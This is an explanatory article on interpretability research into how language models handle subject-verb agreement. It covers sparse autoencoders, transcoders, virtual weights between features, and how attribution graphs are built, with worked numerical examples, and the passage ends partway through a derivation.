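# Transcoder Circuits and Attribution Graphs for Grammatical Agreement in Language Models

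## What does a model have to do to make a verb agree with its subject?

Subject-verb agreement means that a verb's form matches its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The verb matches the subject even when another noun is closer, so "The keys on the cabinet are" has a plural verb although "cabinet" is singular. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn this rule only by training to predict the next word of ordinary text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how a trained network computes its output from its input. Agreement is a good subject for this research because the right answer is rarely in doubt and a researcher can change it by changing a single noun. Researchers usually try to find a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. One recent method for building circuits uses transcoders, which replace some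 of the network's layers with parts that are easier to read.

### Keys, cabinets and attractors

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) set the pattern for later tests. It studied LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that transformers have since displaced, using about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia. Most of the sentences were easy because the subject is often the noun closest to the verb. A version of the network given only the nouns of each sentence still correctly predicted whether the verb was singular or plural about 95 percent of the time.

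The hard cases contain attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's, like "cabinet" above. The full network erred on 0.83 percent of verbs overall. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate was 6.5 percent for singular subjects and 5.4 percent for plural ones, and with four attractors it reached 17.6 percent. That network's only training task was predicting the verb's number. An LSTM trained as an ordinary language model did worse than chance on the harder sentences.

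Transformers do far better, though attractors still cause some errors. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested pythia-1b, a small open model, on 192 pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the right verb the higher probability in both sentences. The fully trained model scored 94.8 percent, and its errors were on sentences with a noun of the opposite number. Ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m had a median final score of 91.7 percent. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) notes that both humans and language models generally make more errors as the number of attractors rises.

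The remaining errors are harder to interpret. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests they may come from models using narrower patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general agreement rule. A network that tracks the subject and one that has enough shortcuts can get the same accuracy on the same sentences, so telling them apart requires looking at the computation.

### Three jobs, and the parts that can do them

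According to Yao and colleagues, even a minimal circuit for agreement must detect and store the subject's number, carry that number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form there. In "The keys on the cabinet", the number becomes available at "keys", but the model predicts the verb three words later, at "cabinet", which is singular. The circuit therefore has to carry the plural number to "cabinet" and use it to favour "are" over "is". The task imposes these requirements, but different networks could meet them in different ways.

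A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every position has its own running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this total the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it:

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and m(i) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head brings in information from other positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and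 multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The pythia-1b model has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, and its stream is 2,048 numbers wide.

Only attention heads can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", because an MLP has no access to other positions. Both attention heads and MLPs can help detect the number and favour a verb form.

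After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. For agreement only two of the scores matter, and the usual measure is the gap between them:

logit difference = logit of the right verb form − logit of the wrong verb form

The logit difference is the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's, and it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A logit difference of 4 after "The keys on the cabinet" means that "are" is about 55 times as probable as "is". Zero means no preference, and a negative value means the model favors the incorrect verb, which is an agreement error.

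### Features and sparse autoencoders

Knowing that the plural is somewhere in a list of 2,048 numbers is not much help. Researchers want units that stand for something, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, held that single neurons rarely do. (Whether neurons are really such poor units has since become a matter of dispute.) Their alternative was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. For an activation x taken from some point in the model, it computes

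f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The first line gives the activity of each feature; ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions v₁, v₂, …, each scaled by its activity, plus a constant b. The error ε is the difference between x and this sum. Training minimises the size of that error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). Because of the penalty, most features stay at zero on most inputs. Ideally, each feature also fires on only one concept (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026), but the training objective contains no term for concepts, so people have to check this feature by feature.

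Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of the six-layer Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. The SAEs captured between 83 and 99 percent of the activations' variance, depending on the location. For Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer open model from Google, the researchers used the public Gemma Scope autoencoders. In both cases they kept the errors in the analysis as separate nodes, so that the features and errors together still add up to the original model.

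*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are single units, such as features or neurons, and its edges represent one unit's causal influence on another. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes, so a plural-noun feature at "keys" is a separate node from the same feature at a later word.

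### The benchmark

Finding a circuit for agreement requires sentences that differ only in the subject's number. Marks and colleagues adapted theirs from *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), for which Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues generated sentences from templates to study GPT-2 and two other early transformers. The benchmark has four types of sentence.

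| Sentence type | Example | Right form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence is paired with one whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" is paired with "The secretary near the cars", which takes "has". "Cars" is an attractor only in the singular sentence, where its number differs from the subject's. Every pair in the two "across" types has one sentence with an attractor and one without, so a circuit found on these pairs describes agreement over a distance in both cases. "The keys on the cabinet" belongs to the prepositional type.

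Earlier work gave a reason to expect the four types to fall into two groups. Finlayson and colleagues set individual neurons in GPT-2 to the values they take when the subject's number is swapped, and measured how much each one shifted the choice of verb. They found two mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent, as in the simple and "within" types. They also found that distance alone did little harm. Adverbs between the subject and verb strengthened GPT-2's preference for the correct form, while a prepositional phrase or relative clause weakened it.

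Researchers still use the benchmark. *RelP* (2025) applied a new attribution method to the same sentences and the same Pythia autoencoders. Arora and colleagues ran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs per type to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

### Scoring a circuit

To test whether a circuit is enough for the behaviour, researchers disable the rest of the model. The standard method is mean ablation, which sets every node outside the circuit to its average activation over the dataset. They then run the model and record the logit difference. The average keeps what all the sentences have in common, but it doesn't depend on whether the subject of a given sentence is singular or plural.

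Write m(M) for the average logit difference of the full model, m(C) for the circuit C with everything else ablated, m(M∖C) for the model with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) for the model with every node ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so a lower score means a more complete circuit. Marks and colleagues subtract the right form from the wrong one, the reverse of the logit difference above, but the sign cancels in both fractions.

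Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 when every node is ablated. If the circuit alone reaches 3.3, its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, meaning it keeps four fifths of the preference for the right verb. If ablating only the circuit leaves 0.85, its completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1, meaning a tenth of the preference remains without the circuit.

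Faithfulness in this sense concerns outputs. Two computations can produce the same logit difference by different internal steps, and neither fraction would register it.

### What the autoencoder circuits contained

Measured this way, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the agreement behaviour of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for that of Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to account for half of it. Two choices in the set-up make the smaller counts look more impressive than they are. Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of the scoring, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. The circuits could also include error nodes, each of which holds an entire vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing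 those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

Human raters found the features easier to interpret than the neurons, giving the 30 most influential features for agreement across a relative clause an average score of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the corresponding neurons.

For a closer look the researchers cut the circuits for that sentence type down to a size they could label by hand, 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. On a sentence like "The girls that the teacher sees", the labels line up well with the three jobs:

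- Features in the early layers detect the number of the noun at "girls".
- Other features detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and at its last word attention moves the subject's number to the position of the prediction.
- Features in the late layers promote verb forms of one number.

Gemma also has a group of features that the researchers call noun phrase number trackers, which become active at a noun and stay active until its phrase ends. One of them is active throughout a phrase with a plural head, except on a singular noun inside it. These features carry the plural number past an attractor by representing it at many positions along the way, whereas Pythia's circuit relies on markers of the clause boundary.

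In both models, the circuits for relative clauses and for prepositional phrases shared over 85 percent of their features. The overlap with the two adjacent types was smaller, in line with what Finlayson and colleagues found in neurons. This is decent evidence against the idea that each sentence pattern has its own shortcut. A large reservation is that both hand-labelled circuits have a faithfulness of just 0.21, so about four fifths of the preference for the right verb depends on nodes outside them.

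### Edges that hold for one sentence

The nodes in these circuits come from a swap. Marks and colleagues take a node's activation u in the original sentence, replace it with its value u′ from the partner sentence, and ask how much the preference between the verb forms changes. Running the model once for every node would take too long, so they estimate the change from a gradient:

effect of u ≈ (∂m/∂u) × (u′ − u)

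The estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients. For an edge from u to a later node d, they multiply three factors:

effect of the edge ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u′ − u)

From right to left, the terms are the difference in u between the two sentences, the sensitivity of d to u, and the sensitivity of the verb preference to d. All nodes between u and d stay fixed, so the edge measures only the direct connection.

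The middle factor, ∂d/∂u, causes a problem when the connection passes through an MLP, for example from a feature of the residual stream to a feature of the MLP's output. It then depends on the slopes of the neurons in between, and each slope depends on the neuron's total input, to which the whole sentence contributes. For example, a toy MLP might have one neuron that computes ReLU(u + s − 1), where u is the activity of a plural-noun feature and s is the sum of the neuron's other inputs. If u is 1 and s is 2 in one sentence, the neuron is on, and a small increase in u passes through in full. If u is still 1 but s is −2 in another sentence, the neuron is off, and the same increase has no effect. The edge has a weight of 1 in the first sentence and 0 in the second, even though u and the model's weights are the same in both.

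Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, concluded that no connection through an MLP is the same for all inputs, and that one can only approximate it for small changes around a given input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. This measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do. Similarly, an edge from a plural-noun feature to one that promotes plural verbs, measured on "The keys on the cabinet", may be absent or much weaker in "The keys that the man lost". Marks and colleagues averaged their edges over many sentence pairs of one type, which reduces the effect of peculiarities in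 single sentences. But as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, an average no longer gives the importance of a connection on any particular input. It still doesn't describe how the MLP behaves on inputs in general.

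## How does a transcoder give connections between features that do not depend on the sentence?

Edges between autoencoder features vary from sentence to sentence because they pass through an MLP whose neurons switch on and off. A transcoder is a much wider MLP that replaces the original. Researchers train it to produce the same output from the same input while keeping only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. Each feature contains its own nonlinearity, so the path from one feature to the next consists almost entirely of additions, and the strength of a connection across additions is the same in every sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues developed this method in 2024 from an idea that two other groups had suggested but not explored.

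### A wide, sparse copy of the MLP

Let x be the vector that enters an MLP at one token position, and MLP(x) the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream there. A transcoder with n features computes

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

TC(x) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

The first line gives the activation zᵢ of feature i. Its encoder vector eᵢ is the direction in the input that the feature responds to. The dot product eᵢ · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points the same way as eᵢ. The bias bᵢ sets how large the dot product must be before the feature becomes active. As in an autoencoder, the second line adds up the decoder vectors dᵢ, each weighted by its activation zᵢ, and then adds a constant c.

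Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. The second is the same penalty that keeps most features of a sparse autoencoder at zero, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The language model doesn't change during this training. Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT2-small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so each of its transcoders has 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in the layer.

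An autoencoder trained on the same layer's output uses the same two equations as a transcoder, but its input is MLP(x), and its loss is the distance between MLP(x) and its reconstruction of MLP(x). It breaks the output into parts but doesn't show how the MLP computed them. In a transcoder, the encoder vector applies to the MLP's input and the decoder vector to its output, so each feature is a hypothesis about a small part of the MLP's computation. An idealised example is "if the current word is a plural noun, add this vector to the residual stream".

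*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared a transcoder with an autoencoder on a model in which every MLP output is a combination of a few vectors from a fixed list. The transcoder did better on every measure, even though the autoencoder's input is the same output it has to reproduce. The same was true at two other levels of sparsity and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. The researchers designed that model for this test, though, and the MLPs of ordinary language models may contain no such list.

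### Splitting a connection in two

Feature i belongs to the transcoder of one layer and feature j to the transcoder of a later layer, both at the same token position. We can derive how much i adds to j in four steps, ignoring normalisation for now.

1. Before its ReLU, feature j computes eⱼ · x′ + bⱼ, where x′ is the residual stream in front of the later MLP.
2. The stream x′ is a sum: the token's embedding, plus the output of every earlier attention head, plus the output of every earlier MLP. The dot product of eⱼ with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so each earlier component has a share of its own. The share of the earlier layer's MLP is eⱼ · MLP(x).
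3. If the earlier transcoder is accurate, TC(x) can stand in for MLP(x).
4. TC(x) is also a sum, with one term for each feature, so the share splits again: eⱼ · MLP(x) ≈ z₁(d₁ · eⱼ) + z₂(d₂ · eⱼ) + … + c · eⱼ.

The term that belongs to feature i is the result:

contribution of i to j = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the sentence, but the factor in brackets is a dot product of two trained vectors and doesn't change after training. This factor is called the virtual weight of the connection because the model has no single parameter with that value. We compute it from the decoder vector of one feature and the encoder vector of another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses the same definition for cross-layer transcoders, except that it first sums the feature's decoder vectors for all the layers in between.

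Feature i's contribution adds to feature j's total before the ReLU, and j stays at zero if that total is negative. The contribution also covers only the direct connection from i to j. Feature i may activate a third feature in a layer between them, which then activates j. The strength of this indirect path depends on the sentence, because the third feature may or may not be active.

The same calculation works at both ends of the model. At the input end, the dot product of eⱼ with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives the direct effect of each token on the feature, which Dunefsky and colleagues call its de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. At the output end, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* lists the tokens whose output vectors have the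 highest and lowest dot products with a feature's decoder vector, since these are the tokens that the feature directly makes more or less likely. For agreement, the useful number would be

dᵢ · (output vector of "are" − output vector of "is")

which gives the feature's direct effect on the logit difference per unit of activation, up to the final normalisation. A researcher can compute it for every feature without running the model on a single sentence.

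### A plural noun in two sentences

An invented example shows what stays the same and what changes. Suppose the residual stream has just three dimensions. An early "plural noun" feature has the decoder vector (2, 1, 0), and a later "plural subject" feature has the encoder vector (0.5, −0.2, 1) and a bias of −1. Their virtual weight is

2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) + 0 × 1 = 0.8

The word "keys" is the subject in "The keys on the cabinet" but not in "The cabinet near the keys". Everything else in the stream at "keys" adds up to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) in the first case and (0.4, 1, −1.5) in the second. The −1.5 could come from an attention head that detects the preposition "near" before the noun.

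| At the word "keys" | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The cabinet near the keys" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "plural noun" | 3 | 2 |
| Virtual weight | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Contribution to "plural subject" | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Contribution of everything else | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Bias | −1 | −1 |
| Total before the ReLU | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| Activation of "plural subject" | 1.7 | 0 |

The connection is equally strong in both sentences, and the plural noun pushes the later feature upwards in both, but not enough in the second. The same weight can therefore lead to different outcomes. In every sentence, though, each unit of "plural noun" activation adds 0.8 to the total for "plural subject" at that position.

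### The same link between autoencoder features

Suppose instead that a researcher has one autoencoder in front of an MLP and another behind it. The autoencoder in front has a "plural noun" feature with activation u, and the one behind has a "plural subject" feature with activation w. The MLP between them has two neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(u + 1)

n₂ = ReLU(2u − p)

w = n₁ + n₂

Here p is the strength of a signal that a preposition came before the noun. Let u be 1 in both sentences. In "The keys on the cabinet", p is 0 and both neurons are on, so a small increase in u raises w by three times that amount, with one third of the rise coming through n₁ and two thirds through n₂. In "The cabinet near the keys", p is 3, so n₂ computes ReLU(−1) and is off. The same increase in u reaches w only through n₁, so the connection from u to w drops from 3 to 1 although u is the same.

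The connection from u to n₂ is 2 in both sentences, and only the state of n₂ differs. The measured strength varied because the researcher treated the whole MLP as one step and so measured across its nonlinearities. A transcoder avoids this by using the units that apply the nonlinearity as its features. The nonlinearity remains, but it is now part of each feature's activation, where one can inspect it directly.

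Plain neurons also have fixed connections, at least in older models such as GPT-2, where each neuron has one vector of input weights and one of output weights. Ameisen and colleagues compare virtual weights to these ordinary neural network weights. The case for using transcoders instead of neurons therefore depends on whether fewer features are active at a time and whether they are easier to interpret, which are empirical questions. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input with different weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that such a neuron responds to roughly a single input direction when it is strongly active, so one fixed vector of input weights describes it only approximately. A transcoder feature has one encoder vector even when the MLP it imitates is gated.

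Another method, from *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), keeps the autoencoders. It trains one on each side of the MLP, with an extra loss term that makes the connections between the two sets of features sparse. One can then see which few input features contribute to each output feature. A single transcoder doesn't provide this information, because its encoder vectors apply to the raw MLP input, which isn't split into features. To find what activates a transcoder feature, one has to compute virtual weights from the features of earlier layers.

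### From "keys" to "cabinet"

So far both features were at the same position, but agreement also needs a path through an attention head, from "keys" to "cabinet". The head multiplies the source vector by its value-output matrix W, which determines what the head copies, and scales the result by the attention weight A. W is fixed after training, but A varies with the sentence and the pair of positions.

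Put this into the derivation, and the contribution of feature i at "keys" to feature j at "cabinet" through one head becomes

A × zᵢ × (eⱼ · W dᵢ)

The term in brackets is again a fixed number, the virtual weight through that head. It is now multiplied by two factors that depend on the sentence.

To continue the example, suppose a head's matrix copies the first entry of a vector into the third place and sets the other entries to zero. It turns the plural-noun decoder (2, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 2). A later feature, "expect a plural verb", has the encoder vector (0, 0.3, 0.5), so the weight through this head is 1. In "The keys on the cabinet", the plural-noun feature has an activation of 3 at "keys". If the head's attention weight from "cabinet" to "keys" is 0.6, the contribution is 0.6 × 3 × 1 = 1.8. In "The keys that the man lost", the activation at "keys" is still 3, because both sentences begin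 the same way and the model has no access to later words. If the attention weight from "lost" to "keys" is 0.2, the contribution is 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6.

Dunefsky and colleagues computed such weights for a task that resembles agreement in that an attention head has to bring a property of an earlier word to the point of prediction. After "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small favours two-digit numbers above 37. The researchers took features of the layer 10 MLP that vary most across such sentences and computed their fixed connections, through one attention head in layer 9, to features in the first MLP. The strongest connections led to features whose de-embeddings had two-digit numbers near the top. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be an accident, and it shows that weights through a head can be meaningful. The researchers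 didn't repeat the analysis for the grammatical number of a subject.

A connection between positions can also take many routes. In pythia-1b, a feature in layer 3 can reach one in layer 10 through any of the 48 heads in layers 4 to 9, and each of these routes has its own fixed weight. The heads in layer 10 don't count, because attention and MLP in the same layer of a Pythia model read the same input. Other routes pass through two or more heads in a row. Which routes matter in a given sentence depends on where the heads attend, so Ameisen and colleagues analyse only the same-position weights as properties of the whole network, and note that those through attention are harder to study.

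Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights as given. They take the weights from a run of the model on the sentence and follow the information that the heads copy, but they do not explain why a head attends to "keys". For agreement, this leaves out much of the problem, because the hard part is choosing the right noun.

### What normalisation changes

Models normalise the residual stream before passing it to an MLP. LayerNorm does this by subtracting the average of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation σ, and multiplying each entry by a trained number. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on the vectors after this step, so the normalisation lies between one feature's decoder and the next feature's encoder.

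Most of it is harmless. Subtracting the average and multiplying by trained numbers are linear operations, the same for every input, and one can build them into the encoder vector once and for all. The division isn't, because σ depends on the entire stream at that position. With it, the contribution becomes

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ) / σ

Dunefsky and colleagues treat σ as a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after normalisation. This approximation ignores that σ would change slightly if feature i were more or less active.

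The claim still holds in part. Since σ is positive, dividing by it can't turn a connection that promotes a feature into one that suppresses it. σ is also the same for all contributions at a given position and layer, so it doesn't change their relative sizes. If "plural noun" contributes eight times as much as another feature before normalisation, it still does afterwards. But the absolute size of a contribution varies between sentences even when the activation is the same. This can determine whether a feature is active, because the bias isn't divided by σ. In the first sentence of the table, the contributions added up to 2.7, above the threshold of 1. With a σ of 3 they would add up to 0.9, and "plural subject" would be inactive. A route through an attention head has two such divisions, one at "keys" before the head and one at "cabinet" before the later MLP.

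### What is fixed, and for what

| Depends only on trained weights | Depends on the sentence |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder vectors | Activation of the earlier feature |
| Virtual weight at one position | Attention weights |
| Virtual weight through a given head | Size of σ |
| De-embedding of a feature | Whether the later feature is active |
| Direct effect on "are" versus "is", per unit of activation and before normalisation | Error of the transcoder, MLP(x) − TC(x) |

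In the strict sense, a virtual weight contains only trained parameters, but the term is sometimes used more loosely. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), a study of image generators, also splits each contribution into an activation and a "virtual weight", but its virtual weight includes the attention weights and the σ of one particular input. With these held at their recorded values, the split is exact and convenient for analysing that input, though the virtual weight would be different for another prompt.

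Newer transcoders often replace the plain ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k features with the highest totals and sets all others to zero. The dot product of decoder and encoder is still fixed, but a feature with a high total can now be inactive if k others have higher totals. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore states the same formula with the condition that it holds for the features selected on the given input.

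A more serious limit comes from the third step of the derivation, which replaces the MLP with the transcoder. The weights are fixed properties of the transcoder, and they describe the model only as far as the transcoder matches it. (Even within the transcoder, a large weight may connect two features that are never active together.) Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values, and looked for features with a close counterpart in the other run. They found 9,800 when each transcoder had about 32,000 features, and only 22,000 when each had a million. A virtual weight between two features that appear in only one run is constant across sentences, but it is hard to justify treating it as a property of Gemma.

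They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP react to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 means the two reactions point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated, a public transcoder for the same layer scored about 0.3. A transcoder can therefore get the output roughly right but respond quite differently from the MLP to a small change in input. The training loss doesn't penalise this difference because it compares outputs, not slopes. A claim such as "more activation here leads to more activation there" depends on the slopes.

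### The first comparison with autoencoders

Transcoders would be of little use if they were far less accurate than autoencoders or had features that nobody could interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues checked accuracy and interpretability in 2024 on ordinary web text, but did not test agreement. They trained transcoders and autoencoders on 60 million tokens, for one layer each of GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They trained the autoencoders on the MLP's output, so that the output of either a transcoder or an autoencoder could replace it.

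The researchers measured sparsity by the average number of active features per token, and accuracy by the model's loss in predicting the next token when the transcoder's or autoencoder's output replaces the MLP's. By varying λ, they obtained transcoders and autoencoders ranging from very sparse to very accurate. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' loss was equal to or lower than the autoencoders' in all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size.

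There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers chose the learning rate through a search on transcoders, and they acknowledged that better settings might have put the autoencoders ahead. Each test also replaced only one MLP, which has little effect in GPT2-small. Even substituting the layer's average output for every token raises the loss by less than about 0.1 nats, so a bad replacement would be hard to detect.

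The interpretability test used 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an autoencoder on the input of the same MLP. The transcoder and autoencoder were closely matched, with about 44 and 48 active features per token and losses of 3.35 and 3.36. A rater looked at the texts that activated each feature most, without knowing whether the feature came from the transcoder or the autoencoder.

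| Rating | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features each, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The more interesting difference is that 16 of the interpretable autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with only 6 of the transcoder's. A feature for plural subjects would have to depend on context, so this result is mildly encouraging for work on agreement, though it comes from one layer of one model.

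The 2024 finding that transcoders are no less accurate than autoencoders doesn't hold in general. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, found that transcoders raised the loss more than autoencoders on the MLP's output in Gemma 2 2B. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, saw the same in Pythia-160M. With 64 active features per token, the transcoder raised the loss by 1.46 percent and the autoencoder by 0.79 percent. However, the transcoder's features were clearly easier to interpret. In one test, a language model read a description of a feature and judged whether a new text would activate it. It was right 77.5 percent of the time for transcoder features and 67.2 percent for autoencoder features.

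Paulo and colleagues also proposed the skip transcoder as a remedy. It adds a trained matrix S to the transcoder, so that the output becomes TC(x) + Sx. This cut the increase in loss to 0.59 percent, below the autoencoder's, and the features remained as interpretable as before. Because Sx is linear, the connections still do not depend on the sentence. An earlier feature can now also affect a later one through S, with the constant weight eⱼ · S dᵢ. But this path bypasses the layer's own features, so the part of the MLP's work that S takes over has no human-readable label.

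## How is an attribution graph of an agreement sentence built?

An attribution graph records which features were active in a single prompt and how much each one added to the others and to the model's output. A researcher needs this information to explain why a model prefers "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", because a virtual weight gives only the general strength of a connection. Dunefsky and colleagues developed the core of the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues extended it in 2025 with a new type of transcoder, nodes for the transcoder's errors, and a way to prune the graph to a readable size.

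### One feature, many decoders

A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP. If a model uses the same information across many layers, such as the fact that "keys" is plural, each layer's transcoder tends to have its own copy of the same feature. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace these copies with one feature, which takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

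Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream in front of the MLP at layer ℓ, and y(ℓ) the MLP's real output. The transcoder computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The first line gives the activations of the features at layer ℓ. The rows of E(ℓ) are the features' encoder vectors, and JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a trained threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The second line reconstructs the MLP's output. D(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors from the features of layer k to the output of layer ℓ, so every feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it contributes to. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term, D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ), usually plus a constant.

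All layers train together on one loss:

Σ |ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)|² + λ Σ tanh(c · |dᵢ| · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. |dᵢ| is the length of the vector formed by concatenating feature i's decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises quickly from zero and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of the active features than a plain sum of activations would be.

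Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

### A copy that is exact on one sentence

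Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's output gives a replacement model. The research model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. Errors build up in the replacement model because each layer's error changes the next layer's input.

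The researchers therefore construct a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only:

1. Run the original model on the sentence. Record the attention weights, the normalisation factors σ, and the input and output of every MLP.
2. Compute the transcoder's features from the recorded inputs, and put their output ŷ in place of each MLP's output.
3. Hold the attention weights and the factors σ at their recorded values.
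4. At each layer and token position, add the missing part e = y − ŷ as a constant vector.

After the last step, every MLP output is ŷ plus the error vector e, which equals y. The residual stream, features and logits therefore match those of the original model exactly. A 26-layer model has 130 error vectors for the five words of "The keys on the cabinet", one per layer for each word.

The match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder works well. A transcoder with no active features would also produce a match, because the error vectors would contain the MLPs' entire output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

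### Why a feature's input is a sum

With the attention weights and the factors σ fixed, attention heads and normalisation are linear. Features and constants replace the MLPs. The residual stream at any point is therefore a sum with a separate term for each token embedding, active feature and error vector.

As in the derivation of the virtual weight, the dot product of this sum with the encoder vector of a feature t splits into one number per term:

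hₜ = A(1→t) + A(2→t) + A(3→t) + …

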